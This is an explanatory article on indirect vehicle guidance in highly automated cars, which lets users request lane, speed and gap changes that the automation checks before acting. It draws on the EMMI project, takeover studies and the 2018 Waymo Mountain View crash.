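# Indirect vehicle guidance in highly automated cars

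## What is indirect vehicle guidance?

Indirect vehicle guidance lets the user of a highly automated car influence how the car drives without taking over. The user asks for a change, such as another lane, a lower speed or a larger gap to the vehicle ahead. The automation checks whether the change is safe at that moment, then carries it out, delays it or refuses it. Researchers developed the idea for cars that let people read or talk during the drive but give them little say in how the car drives.

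A user might look up from a magazine while their car is passing a lorry on a motorway and find the lorry uncomfortably close. The car may have detected the lorry and there may be no danger, but the user cannot tell. They could put up with it, or grab the wheel and steer away after twenty minutes of not watching the road. With indirect guidance, they can also ask the car to move over, for example by pushing a small stick to one side. The automation will then shift the car towards the far edge of its lane if there is room.

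The lorry is a realistic example. The researchers who defined the concept collected situations that might reduce people's trust in a self-driving car, using earlier studies and interviews about journeys as a passenger in buses, taxis and private cars. These situations included large vehicles nearby, motorway roadworks, narrowed lanes and tight overtaking.

RWTH Aachen University's *EMMI* (2024), the final report on a German research project of the same name, defines indirect vehicle guidance as guidance in which the user's input gives no direct access to the car's trajectory, the path and speed the automation has planned for the next stretch of road. The input is an *Anfrage* (a request or enquiry), and the automation checks whether it can meet the request in the current traffic without harming traffic safety. The automation always keeps control over the car's behaviour and responsibility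 for driving safely.

So the user never drives and has no guarantee of getting what they asked for. RWTH Aachen University is not entirely consistent in its wording, because a passage on hard acceleration and braking says users can "command" the car. But the passage adds the same condition, that the manoeuvre must stay within safety limits, so these commands are still requests that the automation may turn down.

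Users can make only a few requests. They can ask the car to move to the lane on the left or right, or to drive off-centre in its own lane. They can change the speed or, when the car is following another vehicle, the following distance. They can also ask for strong acceleration or strong braking. The researchers based this list on what existing assistance systems, such as adaptive cruise control, regulate and on studies of which aspects of an automated drive matter to users.

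The stated purpose is to keep users from feeling that they have lost control. But users can feel more or less in control than they really are. For example, a user might feel firmly in control of a car that refuses half their requests.

### The EMMI project and trust in automation

The EMMI project (*Empathische Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion*, or empathic human-machine interaction) ran from September 2020 to December 2023. RWTH Aachen's Institute for Automotive Engineering worked on it with the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and the companies Cerence, CanControls, Charamel and Saint-Gobain Research Germany. The German economics ministry funded it.

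The project's main concern was trust. Midway through, Oetermann, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2022), in *EMMI*, worried that industry may succeed in building automated cars that people decline to use. They cited a 2018 survey for Germany's technical inspection associations in which 60% of respondents expected self-driving vehicles to improve safety, but 89% had reservations and almost 70% feared technical faults.

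They define trust in automation, following John Lee and Katrina See (2004), as a user's attitude that the system will act as they wish when they are uncertain and vulnerable. The user beside the lorry is uncertain because they do not know whether the car has detected it, and vulnerable because they are sitting in the car.

The project tried to influence this attitude in three ways. The first was an "empathic" on-board agent that would respond to changes in the user's trust, which the system would estimate from signs such as gaze and facial expression. The second was a display of the car's state and surroundings, adapted to the situation, so that users could understand what the car was doing. The third, indirect vehicle guidance, was the only one that let users change anything about the drive.

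Oetermann and colleagues wanted users to have an *appropriate* level of trust, since trust affects whether people use a technology properly as well as whether they use it at all. The abstract of the final *EMMI* report gives the aim as strengthening users' trust. These are different targets. A control that makes people feel safer in a car that is no safer than before meets the aim of strengthening trust, and could easily miss the aim of appropriate trust if those people were trusting enough already. (In the simulator study that closed the project, users did feel more able to influence the drive, but their trust did not rise significantly.)

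### Which cars the idea is for

Engineers usually rate how much of the driving a system does on the scale from Level 0 to Level 5 in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), a standard from the engineering body SAE. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for indirect guidance. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to supervise it continually. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving under defined conditions, and a human has to drive again after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4, the system also drives only under defined conditions, but no human needs to step in to keep the risk down. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page summary from the US road-safety agency, describes the occupant's role at Level 3 as "you must be available to take over upon request" and at Level 4 as "you ride".

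SAE's standard has long assigned the automation level to the feature that is running, not to the car. The same car may drive itself at Level 3 on a motorway and need constant supervision at Level 2 in town.

The term "highly automated" is less precise than the SAE level numbers. The 2021 edition of SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions* labels Level 4 "High Driving Automation". RWTH Aachen University mostly uses "highly automated" for Level 4 and above, but when explaining why it simulated motorway drives, it refers to highly automated systems of Levels 3 to 4, which it expected to appear on motorways first. Level 4 is the main case for indirect guidance, and Level 3 is a less straightforward one.

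A Level 3 car needs a steering wheel and pedals because its user may have to resume driving. The user therefore has familiar controls within reach and can use them instead of making a request. At Level 4, a manufacturer could in principle remove the wheel and pedals, as designers of some concept vehicles have done, and requests might then be the user's only way to influence the car's manoeuvres.

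### Three layers of driving

The difference between making a request to the car and grabbing the wheel is easiest to see in the engineer Edmund Donges's model of driving, which Altendorf, Weßel and colleagues summarise in *Joint Decision Making and Cooperative Driver-Vehicle Interaction during Critical Driving Situations*. Donges divided driving into three layers. On the navigation layer, the driver plans the destination and route. On the guidance layer, they choose manoeuvres, for example whether to overtake. On the stabilisation layer, which Donges also called control, they steer, accelerate and brake to carry out those manoeuvres. The psychologist John Michon divided driving in nearly the same way and named the layers strategic, tactical and operational.

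A request acts on the guidance layer. When the user asks to move to the next lane, they choose the manoeuvre, and the automation works out the steering angles and speeds. An override acts on the stabilisation layer, because it is an input on the wheel or pedals that directly changes the car's motion, against the automation or in place of it. A user who steers sharply away from a lorry also chooses a manoeuvre, but has to perform it themselves.

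Some requests, such as moving thirty centimetres to the left, are hardly manoeuvres. Altendorf and colleagues describe a refinement by Löper and colleagues that helps with these requests by splitting the guidance layer into manoeuvre planning and, below it, trajectory planning. A request for a lane change goes to manoeuvre planning. A request for a larger gap or an off-centre position goes to trajectory planning, as a target that the planner tries to meet within its limits. In both cases, the user neither draws the trajectory nor steers the car.

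Indirect guidance can be confused with takeovers and shared control. In a takeover, the car changes from automated to manual driving, and the human then has to handle all three layers. In shared control, human and automation act on the steering or pedals at the same time, for instance through a steering wheel on which both exert force. *Driving-Task-Related Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Driving* (Walch, Colley and Weber, 2019) distinguishes these two from cooperation by whether the driving mode changes and how long the human has to stay involved. Shared control and cooperation both leave the mode unchanged, but shared control involves the human continuously, while cooperation takes only a short, self-contained exchange on the navigation or guidance layer. The paper excludes the stabilisation layer from cooperation to keep the human out of the actual vehicle control and so avoid the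 problems that come with returning to it. Indirect guidance is a form of cooperation in this sense.

### Settings and requests

*Toward Shared Control Between Automated Vehicles and Users* (Terken and Pfleging, 2020) distinguishes customization from ad hoc intervention. Customization means settings that apply to a whole trip or to all future trips, such as a choice between a relaxed and an assertive driving style. An ad hoc intervention changes what the car does in the current situation. RWTH Aachen University adopted this distinction, and EMMI concentrated on ad hoc requests. Despite its title, the paper proposes that users influence manoeuvres while the system steers, which is closer to indirect guidance than to shared control in the narrow sense.

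Settings are less trouble, but they cannot cover every situation. Terken and Pfleging describe eleven situations in which a human driver would probably act differently from a cautious, rule-following car. Two involve slow traffic, such as lorries on a motorway. The car may wait for a larger gap in the next lane than its user thinks necessary, or stay behind two lorries before an exit when there is still room to pass them. The user's preference depends on the gap and the distance to the exit, so no one can set it in advance. Courtesy also depends on the situation, since a user may want to let one pedestrian cross in the rain without wanting the car to stop for every pedestrian on the pavement.

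In six of the eleven situations, the user asks the car to break traffic rules, in some cases the speed limit. These requests go well beyond EMMI's list of lanes, gaps and speeds within safety limits. But Terken and Pfleging keep the same core condition, that operational control always remains with the system. If a user asks to overtake before the exit, the system should still check that the lane change is safe.

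They also point out a difficulty with requests that does not arise with settings. A user absorbed in a magazine will not see the pedestrian, so for some requests the car would have to detect the opportunity, tell the user and get an answer before it passes. The lorry is an easier case, because the user's own unease prompts the request.

### The argument for indirect guidance

The reasoning behind the concept has four steps. Most of it appears in a single paragraph by Oetermann and colleagues, and much of the beginning comes from Terken and Pfleging.

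Terken and Pfleging argue that users want influence over what the car does, mainly on the basis of eleven situations they chose from traffic observations and talks with colleagues and experts. They also cite a simulator study by Habibovic and colleagues in which participants wanted to influence manoeuvres such as overtaking and parking, but note that those participants had nothing else to do during the drive. People watching a film may care less. Terken and Pfleging say it is unclear whether users would want to intervene ad hoc, and suggest that people who have never driven may accept whatever the car does.

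Oetermann and colleagues cite several studies showing that the ability to override automation raises trust, and add that this holds even for users who never override it. These findings concern overriding, which works even when the automation "disagrees". The argument therefore also assumes that people will trust automation more when they can only make requests that it can refuse, and Oetermann and colleagues offer no separate evidence for this.

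Overriding is dangerous for someone who is out of the loop, meaning they have stopped perceiving, deciding and steering. They lack situation awareness, which is an understanding of what is around the car, what it means and what is likely to happen next. They may also be out of practice at driving. Oetermann and colleagues conclude that overriding is mostly a cognitive challenge for the user and a potential threat to road safety.

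So the user's influence should pass through the automation. Users then keep some influence, and the automation can check ill-informed inputs before the car acts on them. Terken and Pfleging add that users whose car never accommodates their wishes may switch the automation off, possibly at the worst time. How useful the check is depends on how accurately the automation perceives the traffic. It works as intended if the automation has detected a lorry and the user is merely uneasy about it, but if the automation has missed the lorry, it will judge the user's request without that information.

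## Why is it dangerous to take back the wheel?

The case for indirect guidance rests on the assumption that people who have stopped watching the road will drive badly if they suddenly take the wheel. Most of the experiments behind this assumption took place in driving simulators, and in most of them the car prompted the participant to take over. The user beside the lorry gets no prompt and takes over out of unease, at a moment they choose. Researchers know much less about how well people handle this kind of takeover.

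### How users fall out of the loop

When a car steers itself, the user's attention is the first thing to decline. Drivers check the road ahead and the mirrors because they steer according to what they see. Once the car is steering, the user's glances no longer affect its path, and at Level 3 and above the user may look at a phone or a film instead.

The user's situation awareness goes out of date while they look away from the road. On a motorway, a car travelling 20 mph faster than the user's gains about 180 metres on it in twenty seconds, so a lane that was empty when the user last looked up may have a car in it when they reach for the wheel.

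People can also lose track of a situation they are still looking at. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave participants a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions from stored rules. Depending on the condition, participants decided alone, the system recommended an option, it acted once the participant agreed, it acted unless the participant objected, or it decided everything. The researchers then made the system fail, so that participants had to decide for themselves.

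In Endsley and Kiris's study, participants with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed. Awareness dropped most under full automation and less at the intermediate levels, where participants kept part of the decision. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, because someone who watches a system decide does not have to work through the situation as they would when deciding themselves.

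This is partly encouraging for indirect guidance, because a user who asks for a lane change has at least thought about the lanes. But a follow-up, Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), found that people in a simulated control task did best when the automation carried out their decisions, but only while everything worked. When the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the task themselves recovered worse. Indirect guidance also has the user decide and the automation carry out the decision, so making requests may keep users better informed about the traffic without keeping them any readier to steer.

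Users also lose their feel for the controls. How far to turn the wheel or press a pedal depends on the speed, the road and the car, and drivers continuously adjust without noticing. *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation* (Madigan, Louw and Merat, 2018), a simulator study, found that drivers' speed fluctuated more after a takeover, and suggested that they were getting used to the force on the pedals again.

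In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: it takes away the practice people need, yet still requires them to step in when it reaches its limits. In a car, the user gets the controls back in situations the automation cannot handle, often after a long stretch without touching them.

### Hands on the wheel and fit to drive

To take over, a user has to notice a signal or a hazard, look at the road, work out what is going on, choose a response, move their hands and feet to the controls, and act. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes these stages and cites an experiment in which moving the arms from another task to the wheel took longer than noticing the request and thinking about it.

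Researchers disagree about when a takeover is complete. An international standard measures takeover time from the car's request to "the start of manual driving". According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, some researchers take this to mean the first sign that the driver is physically ready, such as a hand on the wheel. Others wait for the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10%. Liang and colleagues prefer the later point. The time people need to get physically ready hardly changes from one situation to another, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex, so it is a poor measure of whether they have understood the traffic.

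Even a deliberate input can come well before the user is fit to drive. Typical takeover times are about 3 seconds, but Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020), in *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, cite earlier studies in which drivers needed up to 15 seconds to stabilise the car's path. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite on-road research in which drivers' gaze took at least 15 seconds to return to its normal pattern. At 70 mph, a driver who first steers after 3 seconds and settles after 15 travels about 375 metres in between.

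Maggi and colleagues had 16 drivers search for arrows on a laptop while a simulated car drove itself for five minutes. The drivers then took over the steering, while adaptive cruise control still managed the speed. After 2, 7 or 15 seconds at the wheel, they got a message to change lanes, and in some trials there was a car in their blind spot. Drivers crashed half as often after 15 seconds at the wheel as after 2 seconds.

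Maggi and colleagues concluded that, soon after a takeover, drivers may be able to keep a car in its lane but still be unprepared for a manoeuvre. This fits the idea that people recover their steering before their awareness of the traffic. The study's crash rates are hard to apply to real roads, though, because its single screen gave drivers no normal view to the side.

### How long takeovers take

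Zhang and colleagues combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Only five of the studies used a real car. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave participants a 60-second countdown.

To separate the influences, they fitted a statistical model that estimates how the average changes when only one condition changes. The baseline is an urgent situation at Level 3 or above. The car gives an audible request, the user is looking at something other than the road but holding nothing, and there are no other road users to consider.

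| Condition | Estimated average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 seconds |
| User has no visual activity | 1.95 seconds |
| Other road users affect the decision | 2.58 seconds |
| Request has no sound | 2.66 seconds |
| User is holding a device | 2.71 seconds |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 seconds |
| Low urgency | 3.43 seconds |
| Level 2 automation | 1.62 seconds |

Holding a device delays the user's takeover by more than half a second. In direct comparisons within single studies, the delay was larger, averaging 1.33 seconds, while a hands-free visual activity added only 0.29 seconds. Closing the eyes beforehand added 1.19 seconds, though few studies tested this. Zhang and colleagues recommend that cars not let users hold devices if an urgent takeover is possible.

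The largest difference in the table is for urgency. Users respond more slowly when they have more time, so a long takeover time can mean that they checked the mirrors and adjusted the seat before acting, while a short one can mean that they had to swerve. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against treating short takeover times as a design goal.

What users can do depends heavily on the time budget, the time between the car's request to take over and the moment the automation reaches its limit. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2017 review by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, in which budgets averaged 6.4 seconds. With budgets of 3 seconds, people took over after 1.14 seconds on average, and with budgets of 7 seconds, after 3.04 seconds. Other reviews judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and about 10 seconds adequate.

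Liang and colleagues argue against any fixed time budget for takeovers. Takeover times are skewed, with a minority of people needing far longer than the average, so a budget based on the average is too short for the slowest users. If the budget is very long, users may treat the early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict each user's takeover time and add a buffer. A user who takes over unprompted has only as much time as the traffic allows, and may not know how much that is.

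Traffic density also affects takeover time. In an experiment by Körber and others that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic (at most ten vehicles per kilometre of lane), 3.32 in medium traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic (at least twenty). Most of the delay appeared once there was a moderate amount of traffic to check. A phone conversation added at most about 0.4 seconds, and drivers in the older group were about as fast as the young ones. Zhang and colleagues mention another experiment that found no effect of traffic density.

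These averages probably underestimate how long ordinary users need to take over. People took over about a second faster the second time they had to do so in an experiment, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same participants under several conditions. Someone who takes over for the first time in months has had no such practice. Studies also tended to leave out participants who did not react at all. Zhang and colleagues say that their results cannot be used to estimate crash risk, because crashes depend on rare, extremely slow responses rather than the average.

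Some evidence points the other way. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' vehicles, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. But these were test vehicles, and the drivers' job was to watch the road.

### How well people drive after a takeover

Takeover time does not measure what the driver does next. Several studies that Zhang and colleagues cite found fast but hazardous responses, with severe braking or steering, when drivers had little time or a high mental workload. Madigan and colleagues summarise simulator studies in which people who took over after a request from the car steered more sharply, made more small steering corrections and braked harder than people who had been driving all along. The effects were stronger when the people taking over had been doing something else during the automated drive.

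Individual ability also matters. In an experiment on collisions during takeovers, *Highly automated driving* (2025) reports that working memory was the key determinant of success, ahead of hand-eye coordination and driving experience. This is plausible if the hard part is keeping track of several vehicles while deciding how to respond to them. It also means that an experienced driver with good control of the car can still be poorly equipped to take over. More surprisingly, people with greater inhibitory control, the ability to suppress an impulse, were more likely to crash.

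### Takeovers that the car did not ask for

Most of this evidence concerns takeovers that users had to make. Zhang and colleagues included only studies in which participants responded to a request from the car or to a critical event on the road, and 486 of their 520 averages came from conditions with a request. They left out takeovers that users choose to make, although indirect guidance is largely meant to replace these.

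Maggi and colleagues argue that deciding to take over without a prompt does not undo the time a driver has spent out of the loop. They cite studies in which drivers judged themselves ready and were not. Their argument counters an older view that unprompted takeovers are safer. Zhenji Lu and Joost de Winter called these takeovers "active transitions" in a 2015 classification, because a driver who decides to take over should be prepared to do so.

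#### Why users step in

Drivers often take over unprompted for reasons that have little to do with danger. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), a study co-written by Porsche engineers, distinguishes mandatory interventions, which the system's design requires, from voluntary ones. It reports that in earlier recordings of everyday driving, most driver-initiated takeovers were voluntary, and that drivers used them to adjust the car's behaviour to their wishes in situations that did not involve other traffic. A driver might intervene in the same few curves on every commute and leave the rest to the system.

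In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024), 17 people used a speed-control system on their daily commutes and noted why they took over. These notes are better evidence of drivers' reasons than a researcher's guess from video. But the participants had to supervise the system, so their reasons may differ from those of someone who had been watching a film.

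Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied takeovers in a Wizard-of-Oz experiment on Dutch roads. Eight professional driving assessors sat in the back of a car with a copy of the driver's controls and a live view of the road, while a hidden human drove. The setup imitated a Level 3 system for traffic jams. The assessors received 88 takeover requests, 34 of them urgent, and took over another 43 times without a request.

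The assessors often took back the wheel because they found the system too slow or too defensive. It left large gaps, and they worried about irritating the drivers behind. One took over to keep up with the traffic, and another because the car was not closing the gap ahead quickly enough. Some of the 43 takeovers probably happened because participants also had to take over before their motorway exit. The number also depended on the experimenters, some of whom let large gaps develop more often than others.

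Most of what the assessors wanted, such as a smaller gap or a different lane, is on EMMI's list of requests. But the study cannot show how well the assessors would have driven, because their steering wheel was not connected to the car. They were also unusual users, who kept checking the mirrors while the automation was on. One attributed this to professional habit.

#### When there is no hurry

Madigan and colleagues measured takeovers in which drivers had time to prepare. Twenty-nine people drove on a simulated motorway, and twelve times in each drive a car moving at 50 mph pulled into their lane about 180 metres ahead. In one drive, participants did all the driving themselves. In another, a Level 2 system drove, and they had to take over to overtake the slower car. (In a third, they used the indicator lever to have the car overtake by itself, and they generally preferred this.)

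After the Level 2 system had been driving, participants waited longer before indicating, 7.1 seconds against 6.0 in manual driving. Their position on the road varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.45 metres against 1.39, and so did their speed. They also changed lanes with stronger sideways acceleration. The difference in position was only 6 centimetres, and nobody was in danger. But the drivers had been told to supervise the system, had no other activity, and could see the slow car well in advance. Someone who had been reading would probably do worse. The experiment also tested only part of an unprompted takeover, because participants had already been told to overtake.

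In the arrow-search experiment, Maggi and colleagues compared the two kinds of takeover in the same people. In one condition, a recorded voice asked drivers to take over. In the other, they had to take over on their own after completing 280 searches. Without the voice, they took 9.5 seconds on average to request control, compared with 5.0 seconds when prompted, and the slowest took more than half a minute. Unprompted drivers also held the wheel 1.25 seconds longer before pressing the button that gave them control.

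This caution seems to have helped, because they made fewer steering corrections later in the drive. During the lane change itself, however, who had started the takeover made no significant difference, and drivers who had chosen their moment were no better at dealing with a car in the blind spot. The sample was small and the difference in takeover time only just reached statistical significance, so these results are suggestive at best.

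A bigger problem is that the drivers were following a schedule. They took over after finishing a task, when nothing was happening on the road and they could take as long as they liked. This may be a fair model of a bored user who feels like driving, but it is a poor model of one who looks up to see a lorry drifting towards them and is unlikely to hold the wheel for a second or two before steering.

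#### When the gap is closing

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides real-world data on hurried takeovers. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 twenty-second clips of takeovers by 364 drivers using Level 2 systems on ordinary roads, with video, speeds, and pedal and steering inputs. They then removed takeovers for turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights, leaving 6,206 in which the driver took over while simply following a lane or another vehicle.

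In about two thirds of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver overrode the system before it switched off. The system switched off a median of only 0.08 seconds later, so in practice a driver who brakes or steers against such a system has to drive from that moment on.

Wang and Zhou measured danger by time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch. They estimated that the typical conflict took about two seconds to resolve and that roughly a quarter lasted longer than five.

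The arithmetic of braking partly explains this result, which therefore doesn't prove that drivers made things worse. If the gap is *s* and the closing speed is *c*, time to collision is *s*/*c*. It rises only once the car's deceleration relative to the vehicle ahead exceeds *c*²/*s*. For a car 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 4 seconds and the threshold is 2.5 metres per second squared. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, any braking above 1.25 metres per second squared is enough to prevent the collision. Braking at 2 would therefore prevent it, but the time to collision would still fall at first.

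We also cannot tell from the data what would have happened if the driver had left the system alone. Wang and Zhou found that drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing faster than their model of human braking predicted. In one typical case, the system hardly slowed the car for most of the approach, and the driver then braked sharply. Some of these drivers were probably right to intervene. But the figures show that a takeover starts when the situation is already dangerous, and the danger continues for a second or two while the driver's braking takes effect.

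Drivers sometimes take over when a collision could be only seconds away. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers, identified by signs such as a small safety margin or a strong reaction from the driver. In 43% the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path, and in 11% another vehicle had suddenly cut in. Among the rapid approaches, 40% had a time to collision of under 2 seconds after the takeover, which is less than the average time people in simulators need to begin responding to a takeover request.

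These drivers were using Level 2 systems and had to watch the road. The studies give no comparable figures for people who were allowed to be absorbed in something else, the group indirect guidance is for. A distracted user would notice the closing gap later and have less time for the same braking. They might also not notice it at all and leave the driving to the car, which is better if the car is handling the situation.

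### The Mountain View crash

A 2018 crash in California shows how a takeover can go wrong even for a trained driver. Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, described it in a blog post and in a form for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

According to Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), a Chrysler Pacifica was driving itself along El Camino Real in Mountain View at about 21 mph on 19 October, in daylight on a dry road. A passenger car to its left began to move into its lane to avoid a box truck that was blocking two lanes. The test driver took manual control "out of an abundance of caution" and began changing into the lane on the right. A motorcyclist who had been behind the Pacifica had just entered that lane to overtake, at about 28 mph. The motorcycle and the Pacifica's right rear corner collided, and the motorcyclist went to hospital with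 injuries.

Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), a post by the company's chief executive, gives the same sequence and adds that the test driver moved away from the car on the left without seeing the motorcyclist. The motorcycle was travelling only 7 mph (about 3 metres a second) faster than the Pacifica and had only just changed lanes. A glance in the mirror a few seconds earlier might have shown it directly behind, with the right-hand lane empty.

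The two accounts agree, but they are not independent, because Waymo also wrote the official form. A Waymo manager certified the form under penalty of perjury, which makes it more reliable than a press statement on speeds, positions and the order of events, but it is not a state investigation.

Neither account suggests that the test driver was disengaged from driving, as someone reading or watching a film would be. He was a professional whose job was to supervise the car, and Waymo says he had trained in defensive driving. He still steered away from a hazard he could see and into one he had not seen. The crash is therefore better evidence about the difficulty of a sudden swerve than about the effects of a long absence from driving. A user who had been reading would have had no better view of the lane on the right and less time to look.

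Waymo went further and claimed that its technology would have avoided the collision. The company simulated the situation without the takeover and found that the car would have slowed down and moved slightly to one side within its lane. Waymo also says the system was tracking the car on the left and the motorcycle, and had correctly predicted what they would do.

A simulation like this can show what the software would have chosen, given what the sensors had recorded up to the takeover, and whether the car had noticed the motorcycle. But once the simulated car departs from the real one, the rest of the scene is guesswork. The driver on the left might have reacted differently to a car that slowed down, and so might the motorcyclist coming up behind it. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Spins Tragedy Into Triumph for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) responded to Waymo's conclusion with "Of course it would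 have." Waymo did not publish the data or assumptions behind its conclusion, so outsiders could not check them.

The choice of case also matters, because a crash after a takeover is by definition a case in which the takeover turned out badly. The Truth About Cars reports that whenever a driver takes control, Waymo simulates what its software would have done. Together, those simulations could show how often test drivers prevented a collision and how often they caused one. The simulation of a single crash cannot show this, nor does it show that the test driver was wrong to worry about a car moving into his lane.

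The simulated response resembles what indirect guidance offers, since EMMI's list of requests includes both slowing down and moving off-centre within the lane. If the test driver had been able to request the lane on the right instead of steering into it, the automation could have checked the lane first and refused. That would have protected the motorcyclist only if the car had detected the motorcycle, as Waymo says it had.

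## Why do users want control they may never use?

The simplest way to prevent bad takeovers is to remove the wheel and pedals or make the car ignore them. Indirect guidance is better than that only if users are worse off without control, including those who would never have intervened. The EMMI researchers believed this is true, and that being able to intervene makes people trust a car more even if they never do.

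### What drivers give up

*Handing Over the Keys* (Linehan, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) defines agency as the subjective feeling of being in control. Psychologists often divide this feeling more finely into the sense of causing an event, the belief that one could change it, and the sense that one's wishes count. A car could restore one of these to a user without the others.

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing something, in this case the car's motion. According to the comparator model, a common account of this feeling, the brain predicts the result of a movement and compares the prediction with what happens. When the two match, people feel they caused the result. A driver who turns the wheel left expects the car to turn left, and it does. A passenger makes no such movement, so the brain has no prediction to compare with the car's motion.

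Researchers measure agency directly, by asking people how much they caused an event, or indirectly, by how people judge time. In 2002, Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported that people perceive a deliberate key press and the tone it triggers as closer together in time than they really are. Researchers therefore treat a shorter estimate of the interval as a sign of stronger agency, although some psychologists think people perceive any cause and its result as closer together, whether or not they were the cause.

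Losing agency can also make people carsick. Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring user comfort in automated driving*, point out that users without active control may struggle to anticipate what the car will do. If they are also reading or watching a film, what they see doesn't match the motion they feel, and they may get sick.

Perceived control is the belief that one could change what is happening. People can have it without doing anything, as David Glass and Jerome Singer showed around 1970. They exposed participants to loud, unpredictable bursts of noise. Some participants had a button that would stop the noise, but the experimenters asked them not to press it unless they had to. Few pressed it, but the group with the button later spent longer trying to solve unsolvable puzzles and made fewer proofreading errors than the group that heard the same noise without one.

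The psychologist Suzanne Miller later offered the minimax hypothesis as an explanation. According to this hypothesis, someone who can end an unpleasant situation knows that it will not get worse than they can bear. This fits an override well, because the user beside the lorry can put up with it for another few seconds knowing that they could steer away. It fits a request less well, because the car may refuse, so the user has no such guarantee. An override might therefore reassure users even if they never use it, in a way that the option to make a request does not.

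Researchers usually measure perceived control by asking people to rate, for example, how much they felt able to influence a drive. Linehan and colleagues cite work by Neville Stanton and Mark Young suggesting that automation weakens drivers' sense of control over the vehicle. They add that perceived control helps people stay attentive and reduces fatigue, so losing it could affect safety as well as comfort when users still have to supervise.

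Autonomy is the sense that one's own wishes count. In Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, it is a basic psychological need that people meet when they act by choice and endorse what they are doing. Questionnaires measure it by asking people to rate how well statements about choice and pressure apply to them. It does not require people to do everything themselves, so someone who has chosen to let the car drive, and likes how it drives, has given up very little autonomy.

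Driving also has a social meaning that a questionnaire about one journey would probably miss. Lionel Robert, who studies trust in automated vehicles, told the University of Michigan School of Information that driving in American culture "has always been about independence". If so, users may resent a car that never does as they ask, even when it drives well. Letting users make requests addresses this loss of independence most directly, but it would not help much if the car refused most of them.

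How strongly people feel these losses varies. Linehan and colleagues interviewed 12 drivers after two simulator sessions, one in an ordinary car and one in a car that monitored their driving and took evasive action when it detected danger. The main problems included loss of agency and confidence. But that car took control away from people while they were driving, which is harsher than letting the car drive from the start.

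Linehan and colleagues also describe two earlier studies with contrasting results. In interviews by Ramm and colleagues, many drivers preferred driving to being a passenger and expected to dislike an automated driver as much as a human one. In a simulator study by Large and colleagues, participants who "commuted" for half an hour a day over five days were generally willing to let the car drive and quickly became absorbed in other things. People may value control more when interviewed about driving than during a dull daily commute.

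### Does an unused override raise trust?

A good test of the claim would give two groups the same automated drive, tell one group that the wheel and pedals worked and the other that they did not, and compare trust between the people in each group who never touched them. Oetermann and colleagues cite three works on the subject. The two whose methods are described below tested something else.

*Trust in driverless cars* (Kaur and Rampersad, 2018) reports a survey about a driverless shuttle planned for Tonsley, an innovation precinct in Adelaide. Dent-Spargo's summary for a robotics law journal, also titled *Trust in Driverless Cars* (2018), reports 101 replies and lists the study's five hypotheses. These were that reliability, security and privacy would increase trust, and that trust and expected performance would increase adoption. None of them is about overriding the car.

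*We asked people if they would trust driverless cars*, the research team's account of its survey in The Conversation, reports that respondents were most unwilling to sit in the driver's seat of a car without a wheel or pedals. They liked the idea of a driverless mode for long trips in light traffic if they could take back control in busier places. They were also hesitant about driverless public transport without a chaperone, which suggests that some people care less about intervening themselves than about having somebody on board who can.

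These answers show that people prefer a car with controls, but not that the controls raise trust. The survey took place before the shuttle trials and asked about imagined journeys, and someone might want a wheel because they do not trust the car.

In a 2016 simulator experiment at Stanford University, 42 people supervised a car that drove itself. For half of them, the car could handle most situations on the route, and for the other half it often handed control back. Each participant saw one of three displays, which differed in how much they showed of what the car had noticed and planned. At the end, another car cut in sharply ahead, but the researchers had arranged the scene so that no collision was possible.

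Thirty of the 42 participants intervened, including 15 of the 17 who said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with the situation. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two levels of automation or the three displays. But every participant could override the car by button, wheel or pedal, so the experiment cannot show what an override adds to trust. It does show how readily people step in when they have no need to, which makes it better evidence for another part of the case for indirect guidance. The researchers concluded that cars would sometimes have to ignore a driver's input, and sometimes give way to it when the automation might be wrong.

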